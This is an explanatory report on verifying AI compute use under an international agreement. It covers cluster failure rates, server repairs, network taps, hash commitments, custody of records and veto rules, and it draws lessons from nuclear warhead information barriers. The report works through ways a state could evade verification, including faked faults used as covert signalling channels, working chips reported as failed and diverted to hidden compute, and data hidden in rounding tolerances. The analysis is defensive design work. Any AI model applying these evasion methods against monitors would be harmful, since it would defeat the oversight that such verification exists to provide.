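Mixed teams make bribery and quiet sabotage harder because each member can report the others, but this works only if the members answer to different governments. According to the forum post on custody, when several cloud operators run the same job, one honest operator can expose a false result, but each operator who holds a secret is another place where it can leak. Likewise, a team of six inspectors from three countries protects better against a false report than a team of two, but worse against espionage.

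Technicians can also make parts easy to remove, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at short notice. The low-trust draft proposes this for its optical parts. Glass fibre stores no data, so the prover loses no secrets when it leaves the building. Few provers would let a rival's laboratory keep a server's hard drive, which does store data.

MIRI would add occasional teardowns of whole racks, at about $4 million per rack. Destroying ten racks would cost about $40 million. If one rack in ten contained a hidden device that the laboratory always recognised, tearing down ten would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. MIRI is unsure whether teardowns favour the inspector or the attacker, but expects that uncertainty to deter some cheating.

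### How often machines fail

Large clusters need repairs every day. Cankaya and colleagues start from Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. That is roughly one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 a day.

Newer figures vary but are of the same order of magnitude. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates from Meta. The table scales each rate to 200,000 chips.

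| Source of the rate | Reported rate | Failures a day at 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 training (2024) | One per 50,000 chip-hours | 96 |
| Meta, job on about 32,000 chips (2026) | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 58, with eight chips per server |
| Meta, cluster of 100,000 chips (2026) | One every 18 minutes | 160 |
| Lablup, 504 newer chips (2026) | 17 in 55 days | About 120 |

Lablup's figure rests on only 17 events, and five of them were general problems such as poor performance. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 per cent of the interruptions on 32,000 chips to hardware, above all to faulty memory. Many of these interruptions do not require a visit, because a restart or reset can clear them.

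*ReviveMoE* (2026), a study of recovery from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that hardware fails at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and that many failures require repair by the vendor. If that rate is per server, a cluster of 25,000 servers would have 500 to 1,250 failures a month.

Cables and their connectors, where taps sit, fail too. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the first failure of a link between a server and the network would probably come within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. At that rate, technicians would have to deal with about 55 broken links a day. Taps at the data centre's outer boundary avoid most of this work because far fewer links cross the boundary.

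### One repair from start to finish

The low-trust draft acknowledges that a full design must secure every stage of the equipment's life but does not yet describe a repair, so the example here is pieced together from its methods and from how companies run their clusters. Suppose a server with eight AI chips fails in the Chinese data centre.

The operator declares the fault because its staff see it first, but they may not know the cause. Lablup found that operators withdraw servers because of confirmed defects, slow performance or caution, and that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of all withdrawals. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven machines, and some of those investigations took days. A treaty therefore cannot demand proof before a server goes offline. It can require the operator to hash the error logs immediately and send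 the hash to the American agency. The hash would expose later changes to the logs, but not logs that the operator faked from the start.

The replacement server should come from stock that both sides have already inspected and sealed. The American agency can then pick a spare at random, so that no supplier knows in advance where a particular server will go. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve. At the same ratio, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 9,500 working spare chips. That is enough for a large data centre, so the spares have to stay unplugged or under the same monitoring as everything else.

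China wants to destroy any data on the broken server, the American agency may want to examine the machine, and the vendor may want it back under warranty. Unlike the main memory, the drives keep their data without power. The two sides could watch a technician destroy the drives, then lock the rest of the server in a room with a seal from each side while they check its serial numbers against the register. If China lets the vendor take the board, it has to accept that an American company will own hardware that once held Chinese models.

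If the operator repairs the server and puts it back, someone has to show that it contains nothing left over from undeclared work. The low-trust draft describes a test in which the verifier fills the server's whole memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A server that answers quickly and correctly has no room for anything else. The test takes tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of racks, and hours for the drives. MIRI warns that an undeclared drive could escape being wiped, so inspectors also have to open the case.

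Both sides then recertify the server. They check that its cables still pass through the taps, record the new serial numbers and run a test job with a known answer. Meta already uses a similar test to find machines that make occasional mistakes, running an exactly repeatable training job on different servers and comparing the results. A correct answer shows that the server computes properly, though it could still contain an extra device. The server returns to work only when both sides have signed.

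To show that the server does nothing during the outage, a technician unplugs its power and network cables, and both sides seal the sockets. The power meter should show a drop equal to one server's power draw.

A broken tap is more serious, because its link may be carrying traffic that nobody records. The safest rule for the United States is to close the link until the tap works again. But if the tap came from the United States, that rule would let its maker cut off the data centre by making the tap fail. A second tap on the same link, from a different supplier, would let work continue if one tap failed.

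### What a false fault can hide

A prover can use failures to send messages past the taps. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre that answers customers' requests and sometimes fails partway through an answer. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, the prover can choose among 8,000 stopping points, so each failure conveys log<sub>2</sub>(8,000), or about 13 bits. With 96 failures a day, the prover could send roughly 1,250 bits a day.

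The rate is far too low for stealing a model, since a one-terabyte file would take more than 17 million years to transfer. But 1,250 bits a day is enough for about 150 letters of text, which could report the result of a secret computation. The highest of Meta's newer failure rates would raise the total to about 2 kilobits a day. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the entire data centre is answering requests at full speed, and they use failure rates from training because they found none for answering requests.

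The bound also holds only if the prover has a normal number of failures. A prover who faked ten times as many could send ten times as much, but the verifier would see the increase in the hashed traffic. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening for suspicious failure rates. If even 1 kilobit a day is too much, the device at the boundary could garble the message by adding false failures of its own, though this would interrupt some honest answers.

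The verifier can use its own equipment against the prover in the same way. In the low-trust draft, a verifier's device rigged to give wrong results can leak one bit each time it does so, because the mismatch blocks an expected report. The two sides would therefore agree on a maximum number of faults. With a limit of one a week, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take almost five years. Investigators would still have to tell accidental faults from deliberate ones.

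Machines that are supposedly out of service may be a larger danger than hidden messages. If each of 96 daily failures takes an eight-chip server offline for one day, about 768 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the cluster, are out of service at any time. If someone secretly kept those chips running together at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 15 days. Unplugging the servers in front of both sides prevents this more reliably than any error log.

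A prover could also report working chips as failed and move them elsewhere. If 500 servers failed each month, the lower of IBM's rates, and one in ten of those failures were false, the prover would gain 50 servers containing 400 chips a month, or 4,800 chips a year. It could install them in a building whose cooling plant would not look unusual from outside. To prevent this, inspectors have to see the remains of every chip removed from the register and check its serial number before the removal crew takes it.

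## Who keeps the raw records, and who approves what leaves the site?

Suppose that the Chinese data centre now has network taps at its boundary, properly installed and guarded, which record everything that crosses them. The value of that record depends on who has the power to record the traffic, store it, examine it, and release the findings. A party can hold one of these four powers without the others. For example, a tap's owner may record traffic that it can't read, and a company may store every record without having any say in which ones the other side examines.

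*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates recording from analysis. The taps record everything but do very little with it, so they can be simple. The complicated analysis happens later, on other machines, and covers only a small random sample.

### Who should store the records?

| Custodian | What it could delete | What it could read | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
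| Prover | Anything, but the gap shows if the verifier asks for that record | Everything, as it can already | Any record, though only by openly failing a check |
| Verifier | Anything, including records that would clear the prover | Everything, unless the prover encrypts it | Evidence in the prover's favour |
| Third party | Anything | Everything, unless the prover encrypts it | Evidence that either side needs |
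| Shared: encrypted records, with the key split between the parties | Whatever is on the disks, if one party controls them | Nothing alone | Its piece of the key, which may block everyone |

Leaving the raw records with the prover creates no new confidentiality risk, because the prover already has the data. The prover may have a motive to alter the records, but hashes address most of that risk. Cankaya (2026) argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the prover can store everything without weakening the evidence, as long as the hashes are secure.

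Encryption reduces the risk in the other arrangements but does not remove it, because a rival can keep an encrypted copy until someone breaks the encryption. The low-trust draft does not allow confidential data to leave the site even in encrypted form. A reasonable compromise would be a backup kept on the same site under a seal from each side, so that the prover could not secretly destroy it and the verifier could not remove it from the site.

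### Commit and challenge, step by step

The procedure has two phases. The first runs all the time, and the second only when the verifier wants to check something.

1. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, regardless of where files begin and end.
2. The hashes travel down a fibre that delivers the same signal to both sides. Each side stores them and notes when they arrived.
3. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending hashes and nothing else.
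4. The prover stores the plaintext, meaning the readable data, with a list of what each run of hashes contains.
5. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a secure facility at the data centre, over a link that works in one direction only.
6. The prover feeds in the data behind those hashes. The facility hashes the data again and compares.
7. If they match, the facility reruns the work, checks it against the rules and prepares a report.

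The prover has to commit to its records before it learns which ones will be checked. A prover who knew this in advance could alter just those records. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) likewise requires the prover to send its commitment before it receives the random challenge. The commitment also has to fix each record's position in the sequence. Otherwise the prover could answer a question about Tuesday's traffic with a harmless record from Monday.

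Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge on that hash, the prover has to supply both prompts and both answers. Putting more packets in each hash means fewer hashes to store but more work per check. With one hash a month, a single challenge would require rerunning the whole month's computation.

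Very small groups have a worse problem, because the verifier can guess what is in them. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covers one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match, which reveals the prover's plaintext even though it never left the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner, which could try 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> hashes in a month, enough to guess about seven tokens of ordinary text. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

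Both sides need to keep the hashes. If only the United States had them, it could invent one and accuse China of failing to produce the matching data. The tap signs its hashes, so if China had its own copies, it could respond with the signed original for the same position. Two conflicting signed hashes would cast suspicion on whoever controls the tap.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the prover handed over the same data the tap hashed, without editing them in between. Because the tap made the hash, the prover also could not have faked the data from the start, as it could with logs it hashed itself.

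A match does not prove that the tap captured all traffic. Traffic on an untapped fibre has no hash, so a verifier could check every record in the archive without detecting it.

The hashes could also disappear on the way to the verifier. Cankaya lists dropped, delayed and forged commitments among the main threats. The low-trust draft mentions a possible defence, in which the tap signs a running summary of all its hashes so far. Removing one hash would then make the later summaries wrong.

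These summaries use a hash tree, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes as a standard way to commit to a lot of data at once. The tap hashes the record hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. Changing any record would change that final hash. To show that a record is among a million in the tree, the prover supplies the record and about 20 hashes, one for each level.

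Power meters offer an independent but imprecise check for work missing from the records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier who reruns the declared work on its own hardware to measure its energy use. Any metered energy beyond that amount could have powered hidden work. But the energy used per operation depends on the number format and the data, and the prover chooses both for the hidden work. The verifier's hardware and cooling will also differ somewhat from the prover's. Honest records therefore help narrow down the energy used by declared work, but they are little help in estimating how much computing the remaining energy could have powered.

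### How long to keep the records, and at what cost

Storage is cheap compared with the rest of an AI data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips answering customers at full speed would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year, plus 200 petabytes of hashes for the verifier. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing the plaintext would take 45,000 drives and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. They deliberately chose a pessimistic figure for the amount of data, assuming that every token travels in a separate packet with 200 bytes of wrapping, but they counted only one copy and only the drives. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month adds around 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model on it.

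Cankaya considers the traffic between chips inside the data centre far too large to keep in full. The prover could try to regenerate it when challenged, but a copy with even a small error would be useless because its hash would not match. The taps might have to store a small random sample themselves, which would give their owner custody of some plaintext.

If the traffic is encrypted, the prover must keep the keys as well as the records. Customers pay for a chip's protected mode as a security feature, but if that mode creates temporary keys that even the data centre's operator can't see, nobody may be able to read the records later.

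The harder disagreement is over how long to keep the records. The low-trust draft proposes keeping old ones available so that the verifier can examine them again with newer software. A cheat would then have to fool both today's software and whatever exists in five years. To rerun an old job, the facility needs the same model, the same software versions and a note of how many requests the chips processed together, as well as the recorded traffic.

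Baker and colleagues prefer to keep sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days when nothing looks wrong. Prompts may contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will not retain data. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting large customers keep their own logs and exempting small ones. Each customer that keeps its own logs would need a row in the control table, because it could lose the evidence for its own jobs.

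Sampling could reduce how much raw data the prover has to keep. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose hashes blindly and the prover keep only the matching data. They warn that if the verifier chooses while the work is still running, the prover can change its behaviour in response. The prover could instead keep everything for a week, let the verifier draw 10,000 records, and delete the rest. If one record in a thousand was false, the sample would almost certainly include at least one false record. But it would probably miss a single forbidden job, so the parties might keep training records for much longer, since these are less private than customers' prompts.

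### Lost records

Some of the 45,000 drives will fail, which may leave records missing. The low-trust draft treats a missing record as a failed check. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may likewise presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. The rule has to be strict because a lenient one would let the prover deliberately lose records that incriminate it.

But counting a missing record as a failed check is hard on an honest prover. A check of 3,200 random records has a 96 per cent chance of failing a prover who has accidentally lost one record in a thousand, the same as its chance of catching one who has misreported one in a thousand. Keeping a second copy on separate equipment solves most of the problem. If each copy independently loses one record in a thousand, both copies of a given record are lost one time in a million, and an honest prover fails about 0.3 per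 cent of such checks. That seems worth doubling the storage bill. The agreement could also require the prover to report losses before the verifier picks its sample, so that the prover cannot invent a drive failure after seeing which records were chosen.

### Labels that nobody has checked

The verifier receives a stream of hashes and can't tell from them which data is a customer's prompt and which is a software update. One file may also be spread over thousands of hashes. The prover can therefore supply a manifest, a list stating what each run of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.

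The low-trust draft treats these labels as unverified but harmless because the facility can compare them with the data, but that holds only for records the verifier challenges. If American inspectors request only customer answers, China can label a forbidden job as a file download and nobody will check it. One commenter on the draft worried that the prover seems to control too much, including how work maps onto hashes. The verifier can guard against this by drawing some of its sample from all the hashes, regardless of label, and using the manifest only to choose extra checks.

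### Who examines, and where

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* sets out three options for rerunning the work. The prover can do it in an enclosure the verifier controls, or the verifier can do it in an enclosure the prover controls. Alternatively, the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the private data.

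Baker and colleagues describe a version of the second option. The verifier supplies and operates the computers used for the examination, because it has to believe the results. The prover controls what is released by controlling the outer room, restricting all communication with the outside and searching people as they leave.

The low-trust draft leaves open how many such facilities to build. Putting one in each data centre keeps the data on site but creates more places where secrets could leak. A shared facility is easier to guard, but the data have to leave the site to reach it.

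### Why the prover wants a veto

A machine that has examined the plaintext may hold the prover's most valuable secrets, and its report goes to a rival government. The prover will want to read the report first and block it if it contains anything unexpected.

Keeping reports very short reduces the risk of leaking secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a yes-or-no verdict reveals one bit, whereas a few kilobytes could give away an algorithm or some training data. The low-trust draft cites a protocol in which an AI auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error, which is two bits. In the draft's own design, a clean report contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about, which both sides already have. A bad report can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The prover can work out in advance what an honest report should look like.

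An unlimited veto would defeat the purpose of the checks, since the prover could block every report of a violation. The verifier would still know which reports were blocked, though. Suppose the United States runs 1,000 checks on China, and ten would reveal a violation. If China vetoes those ten reports and one clean one, ten of its eleven vetoes conceal a violation, so the United States learns nearly as much from a veto as from a report. China's best response would be to veto more clean reports. If it vetoed 50 clean reports, only one veto in six would conceal a violation, and China could pass each one off as ordinary caution.

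The agreement therefore has to limit vetoes or require reasons for them. It could, for example, let the prover object to the wording of a report but not to the verdict. After an objection, the facility would send only a yes or no.

### Three ways a check can stop

In the low-trust draft, each side has its own examining machine, and a report leaves the site only if the machines agree. The draft does not give the prover a free veto. A check can end early in three ways.

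| What happens | Possible causes | Who could cause it on purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record is missing or doesn't match its hash | Lost, altered or hidden data | The prover | The prover fails the check |
| Rerunning the work gives a different output | False settings, a technical fault, or different work from that declared | The prover | Investigation |
| The examining machines disagree | A faulty or rigged machine | Either side | No report leaves, and an investigation begins |

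A failed recomputation is the hardest to interpret, because computers round numbers as they go, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The verifier could accept small differences, but the prover could then hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the tolerance in one current method leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Across 200,000 chips, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

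The facility therefore needs to reproduce outputs exactly. A critic commenting on the low-trust draft argued that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would make this impossible. The critic then conceded that this requirement is easier to meet when a finished model is answering requests, but still expected trouble with training.

Repeating a failed recomputation shows whether the examining machine made a random error. It does not help if the prover's chip made the error months earlier, because a correct rerun will never match the faulty original. An honest prover would then have to show that the chip was defective, which is a good reason to keep the chip's error logs for as long as the recorded traffic.

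### One bit per refusal, and sometimes more

A rigged American machine can leak one bit by giving a wrong answer, because the resulting disagreement blocks the report and the missing report is the signal. China therefore cannot stop the leak by inspecting every outgoing message.

With one check a week, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take almost five years under the low-trust draft's limit on such faults, or fault budget.

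The same budget allows a larger leak when there are more checks. If there are 1,000 checks a week and the machine may spoil one, it can choose which one to spoil, or spoil none. That gives it 1,001 choices, or about 10 bits a week, which is enough to leak the key in 26 weeks. The facility can cut the leak back to one bit a week by holding all the results and releasing one combined verdict at the end of each week. If that verdict is bad, the verifier has to ask a further question to find out which record was at fault.

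The budget also has to allow for accidental disagreements between machines. If these happen once in 10,000 checks and the machines run 1,000 checks a week, accidents alone would exceed a budget of one fault a week about once in four years. If accidents were ten times as common, they would exceed it about once a month, which is too often for the budget to be useful. No one has measured the real rate because the facility hasn't been built.

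China could abuse the budget too, by having its machine disagree whenever a report would be damaging. The rules should therefore require a blocked check to be repeated on replacement machines. The hash still exists, so China would gain only a delay.

### After an unexplained failure

Critics of the low-trust draft see false alarms as its weakest point. Some rules are easy to check, such as whether a model is on an approved list. Others, such as a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns, require judgement, and under the draft, AI inspectors would screen the data. If the inspectors wrongly flagged 1 per cent of records, 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false alarms. A patient cheat could wait until the verifier was used to dismissing alarms, then break the rules without needing to avoid detection.

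The draft calls for testing to find out how often false alarms occur and why, but leaves how to investigate them largely to politics. Baker and colleagues suggest several steps. The verifier first asks for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then sample the suspicious site more heavily. If the question is still unresolved, the prover can allow longer reports or let more people read the records, starting with its own employees and perhaps ending with the verifier's inspectors. Each of these steps gives up some confidentiality to recover integrity. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the data centre shut down during the investigation, which would be expensive for the prover even if the cause turned out to be a faulty drive.

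## Has arms control ever produced electronics that both sides trust?

A machine that checks a rival's computing records must read secret data but reveal only whether the rival is complying. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on the same problem for warhead inspections since the late 1980s. They have built several working prototypes, but none has satisfied both sides. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) attributes this to a lack of trust in the electronics that process the data.

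States have accepted a rival's instruments in easier cases. Under two US-Soviet missile treaties, INF and START, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors (Seager 2007, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*). Inspecting warheads is harder because the readings themselves are secret.

### A yes or no from secret readings

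A treaty that limits warheads may require a state to show that the object it is about to dismantle is a warhead. Radiation measurements can show this, but detailed ones would also reveal how much nuclear material the object contains and how that material is arranged. Arms-control specialists call the warhead's owner (the prover) the host and the other side (the verifier) the inspector.

An information barrier is the hardware, software and procedures that process the secret readings and release only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The inspector must verify that the device is genuine and that the light reflects the real measurement, which is called authentication. The host must verify that the device does not leak secret information, which is called certification.

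Some devices test for attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a recording of the radiation from a warhead that both sides believe is real. Comparing an object with a template takes only a simple detector and a few minutes, whereas measuring attributes can take hours. But the template is secret, so somebody has to store it safely, and the inspector needs a reason to believe that the original warhead was real. Kütt and Glaser suggest picking that warhead at random from a missile while the inspector watches.

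The inspector's main fear is a hidden switch that makes a device work properly in tests but give false results in use. Tolk warns that performance tests will not find one (*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, 2007). A researcher quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) points out that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can get a green light whenever it wants.

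Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever goes last could alter it. The inspector can't take the device home afterwards, since it might still hold secrets from the warhead. As a result, the inspector may never open the device that produced the evidence.

### Who built what

| Device | Builder | Main processor | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (proposed 1988) | Brookhaven National Laboratory, US | Intel 186 | US exercises with warheads |
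| Trilateral Initiative devices (from 1999) | US laboratories, then a Russian one | Intel 386 and 486 in an early US version | Demonstrations |
| TRIS (from 1999) | Sandia National Laboratories, US | 586-class | Third generation by 2024 |
| UK–Norway barrier (from 2007) | Both countries together | 8-bit ATmega 2560 | Tests on plutonium samples |
| IBX II (2019) | Kütt and Glaser | 8-bit MOS 6502 | Tests on weak laboratory sources |

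CIVET, proposed in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988), was one of the earliest information barriers. Brookhaven built its computer as a single custom circuit board with few functions. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET checked warheads and their components in several US government exercises. In one demonstration at Pantex, the American warhead assembly plant, CIVET and two other systems clearly distinguished different types of weapon, according to *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014). Telling apart two weapons of the same type proved very difficult.

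Engineers from Brookhaven and a Russian research institute also examined the board's design together, as Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues describe in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*. A joint study of a design is far less than a decision by either country to rely on the other's board.

**The Trilateral Initiative.** From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a way to let the agency monitor plutonium from weapons without learning its secret properties. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), which has authors from all three parties, sets out three checks for a measuring device: whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass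 exceeds an agreed threshold.

In the device's open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. In secure mode, they saw only yes or no, and a separate watchdog circuit cut the power, erasing the memory, if anyone intruded. The measuring electronics received no signal about which mode was on, so they should have behaved the same way in both. This makes it harder to build a hidden switch that changes the device's behavior in secure mode, but the object being measured could still trigger one, because the unclassified samples may be quite unlike the secret ones.

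American engineers built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. The engineers had no diagnostic information in that mode, so they spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested adding a display that would show error codes only to the host. An AI verification facility that reports only a verdict would be just as hard to repair.

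VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, developed and built a later version under contract with Los Alamos in the United States, according to *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*. Its builders demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended. The safeguards consultant Shea says the initiative ended for political reasons, after elections changed the leadership in both countries and the new governments called the effort a success and abandoned it. But in a talk summarised in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea also listed authentication of the instruments among the problems still unsolved.

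The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compares a warhead with a template. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) assume that the host will supply the system, because they rank protecting the warhead's design above the inspector's confidence. The inspector therefore needs ways to check the host's machine.

TRIS contains two identical small computers separated by a thick steel plate. The "red" one handles the secret readings, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. Once measurement begins, they exchange only whole numbers, sent as light through pinholes in the plate, and each number stands for a message written in advance. The red computer can therefore make the black one display "confirmed", but it has no channel for sending a spectrum. A compromised red computer could still leak a few bits through its choice of permitted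 messages.

To check the firmware, the inspector types in a fresh number, which works like the nonce in a remote attestation. Each computer hashes this number together with all its programs, and the hash must match the one from an identical machine the inspector trusts. TRIS also avoids a problem with Nvidia's chips, which is that the manufacturer installs their keys. In TRIS, each side contributes a random number, and the red computer combines the two into a private key that neither side can work out from its own number. The key signs the template and disappears when the power goes off.

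Sandia made the case from welded stainless steel. Metal crystallises randomly in a weld, so an electromagnetic scan of about ten minutes can identify the case and reveal whether anyone has opened it. When Sandia tested this on a case that had been drilled and repaired, the scan found holes as small as 1.6 millimetres across.

*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) describes two gaps in TRIS. The unit that sorted the detector's signals sat outside the protective case, and the firmware check did not cover data held on one programmable chip. The new version fixed both. The suspect machine also computes its own hash, so a trojan in the processor could in principle hash a clean copy of the programs while running others. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a design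 that puts the two computers in separate cases and turns the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

In the **UK–Norway Initiative**, Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together from ordinary commercial parts and published the plans and software. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so they could not share any information that might help someone build one. An early version of the barrier detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for plutonium. A later version checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold.

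According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), engineers tested this version in 2012 on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with European inspectors present. They also wrote the software in two languages to see which would be easier to authenticate. One was Ada, a readable programming language that a compiler translates for the machine, and the other was assembly code, which is close to the machine's instructions. The two governments call the result a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in practice.

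One of their exercises, in 2010, shows why. Norwegians played the inspectors at a British weapons establishment, and the hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was made, for security reasons. Without that information, even authenticating every chip would not have let the inspectors judge the seals or the detector, or rule out that the hosts could fake the measurement.

*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) later applied the method to used reactor fuel, which Norway can handle without access to a nuclear weapon.

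Many of these devices were more complex than their designers wanted. Kütt and Glaser note that one American version ran Windows XP, and that their own earlier prototype ran Linux on a board with proprietary parts. In 2019 they turned to the Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the complete circuit from photographs and built a working copy from separate transistors.

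The old processor is fast enough. The detector records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, and the computer sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, *M*, with the template's count, *T*, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

If the template has 1,000 counts in a bin and the object has 1,100, that bin adds 10 to the total. The object fails if the total is above an agreed limit. Kütt and Glaser ran 150 measurements on a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 on the same source with a little caesium added, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

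Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a 1970s processor such as the 6502. It has too little computing power to run much hidden software, and nobody making processors in the 1970s could have planned a trojan for a warhead detector that did not yet exist. The second argument holds only if the chip really is that old. Someone could make a counterfeit 6502 today, so they propose comparing the chip with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, or confirming its age. The prototype also contains a ready-made power module and a converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers, and both would need separate checks.

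### Choosing among identical copies

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, offer a way around the argument over who examines the device last:

1. The two sides design the device together and produce several identical copies.
2. The host examines every copy in private and certifies it.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
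4. The inspector's laboratory examines the copies it took home, and both sides seal the rest as spares.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together, then use it on the warhead.

The host is the last party to examine the device in private before it is exposed to the host's secrets. The inspector never opens that device but can examine others that the host could not distinguish from it in advance.

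Suppose the host secretly alters five of ten copies, and the inspector randomly picks one to use on the warhead and another to take home. There is a 28 per cent chance that the copy used on the warhead is altered and the one taken home is clean. If the inspector takes four home, the chance that the warhead copy is altered and all four are clean falls to 2 per cent. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration and that nobody swaps a copy after the choice. The inspector therefore has to watch the chosen copy inside the host's building until the inspection is over. MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry it out in practice is poorly understood.

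The scheme does not settle who supplies the parts. If both sides buy from the same factory, every copy could contain the same trojan, and the laboratory might miss it every time. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the purchaser stays anonymous so that the supplier cannot prepare special parts. The purchaser should buy enough processors to last the whole agreement, preferably from one production batch, and should also buy the software's compilers anonymously. Helguero and Hammon, in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, propose supplying the machine and its programs separately.

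Blind buying would work for a network tap made from common parts, but not for 100,000 AI accelerators, because any seller would notice an order that large.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Another approach ensures that the device never holds the secret readings. A group at Princeton adapted zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. According to R&D World, the host loads the detectors before the measurement with the complement of what a real warhead should produce. If the object is genuine, the measurement and the preloaded complement cancel out, leaving only random noise.

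Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The host secretly preloads them with 700 and 300. After the measurement, both show about 1,000, so the inspector cannot work out what the warhead added to either. A fake that added 450 counts to the first detector would bring it to 1,150 and be detected. Some detectors store their counts physically, for example as visible bubbles in a gel, so keeping the preloaded counts secret doesn't depend on a chip.

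The inspector still has to trust that the preloading is correct. GlobalSpec notes that the template, the preloading and the detector are all off-limits to the inspector, which weakens the evidence. A host with a fake warhead could preload the complement of the fake. To deter this, the inspector could choose at random which preloaded set to use on a trusted warhead and which to use on the object being inspected. A false preload would then show up on the trusted warhead half the time. This again requires a guarded warhead that both sides believe is real.

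MIT researchers use a neutron beam and a filter that physically scrambles the measurement, according to I-Connect007. Protecting the host's secret then depends on the filter, so the inspector needs some assurance about what is in it.

### How the IAEA handles its equipment

The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has far more experience with electronics in facilities run by others. MacArthur and colleagues call most of its inspections "inspector-driven", meaning that the agency designs and builds the instrument and satisfies itself that it works, and the host then has a chance to certify it. For warhead inspections, the host has usually built the device, and the inspector has had only a very limited look at it.

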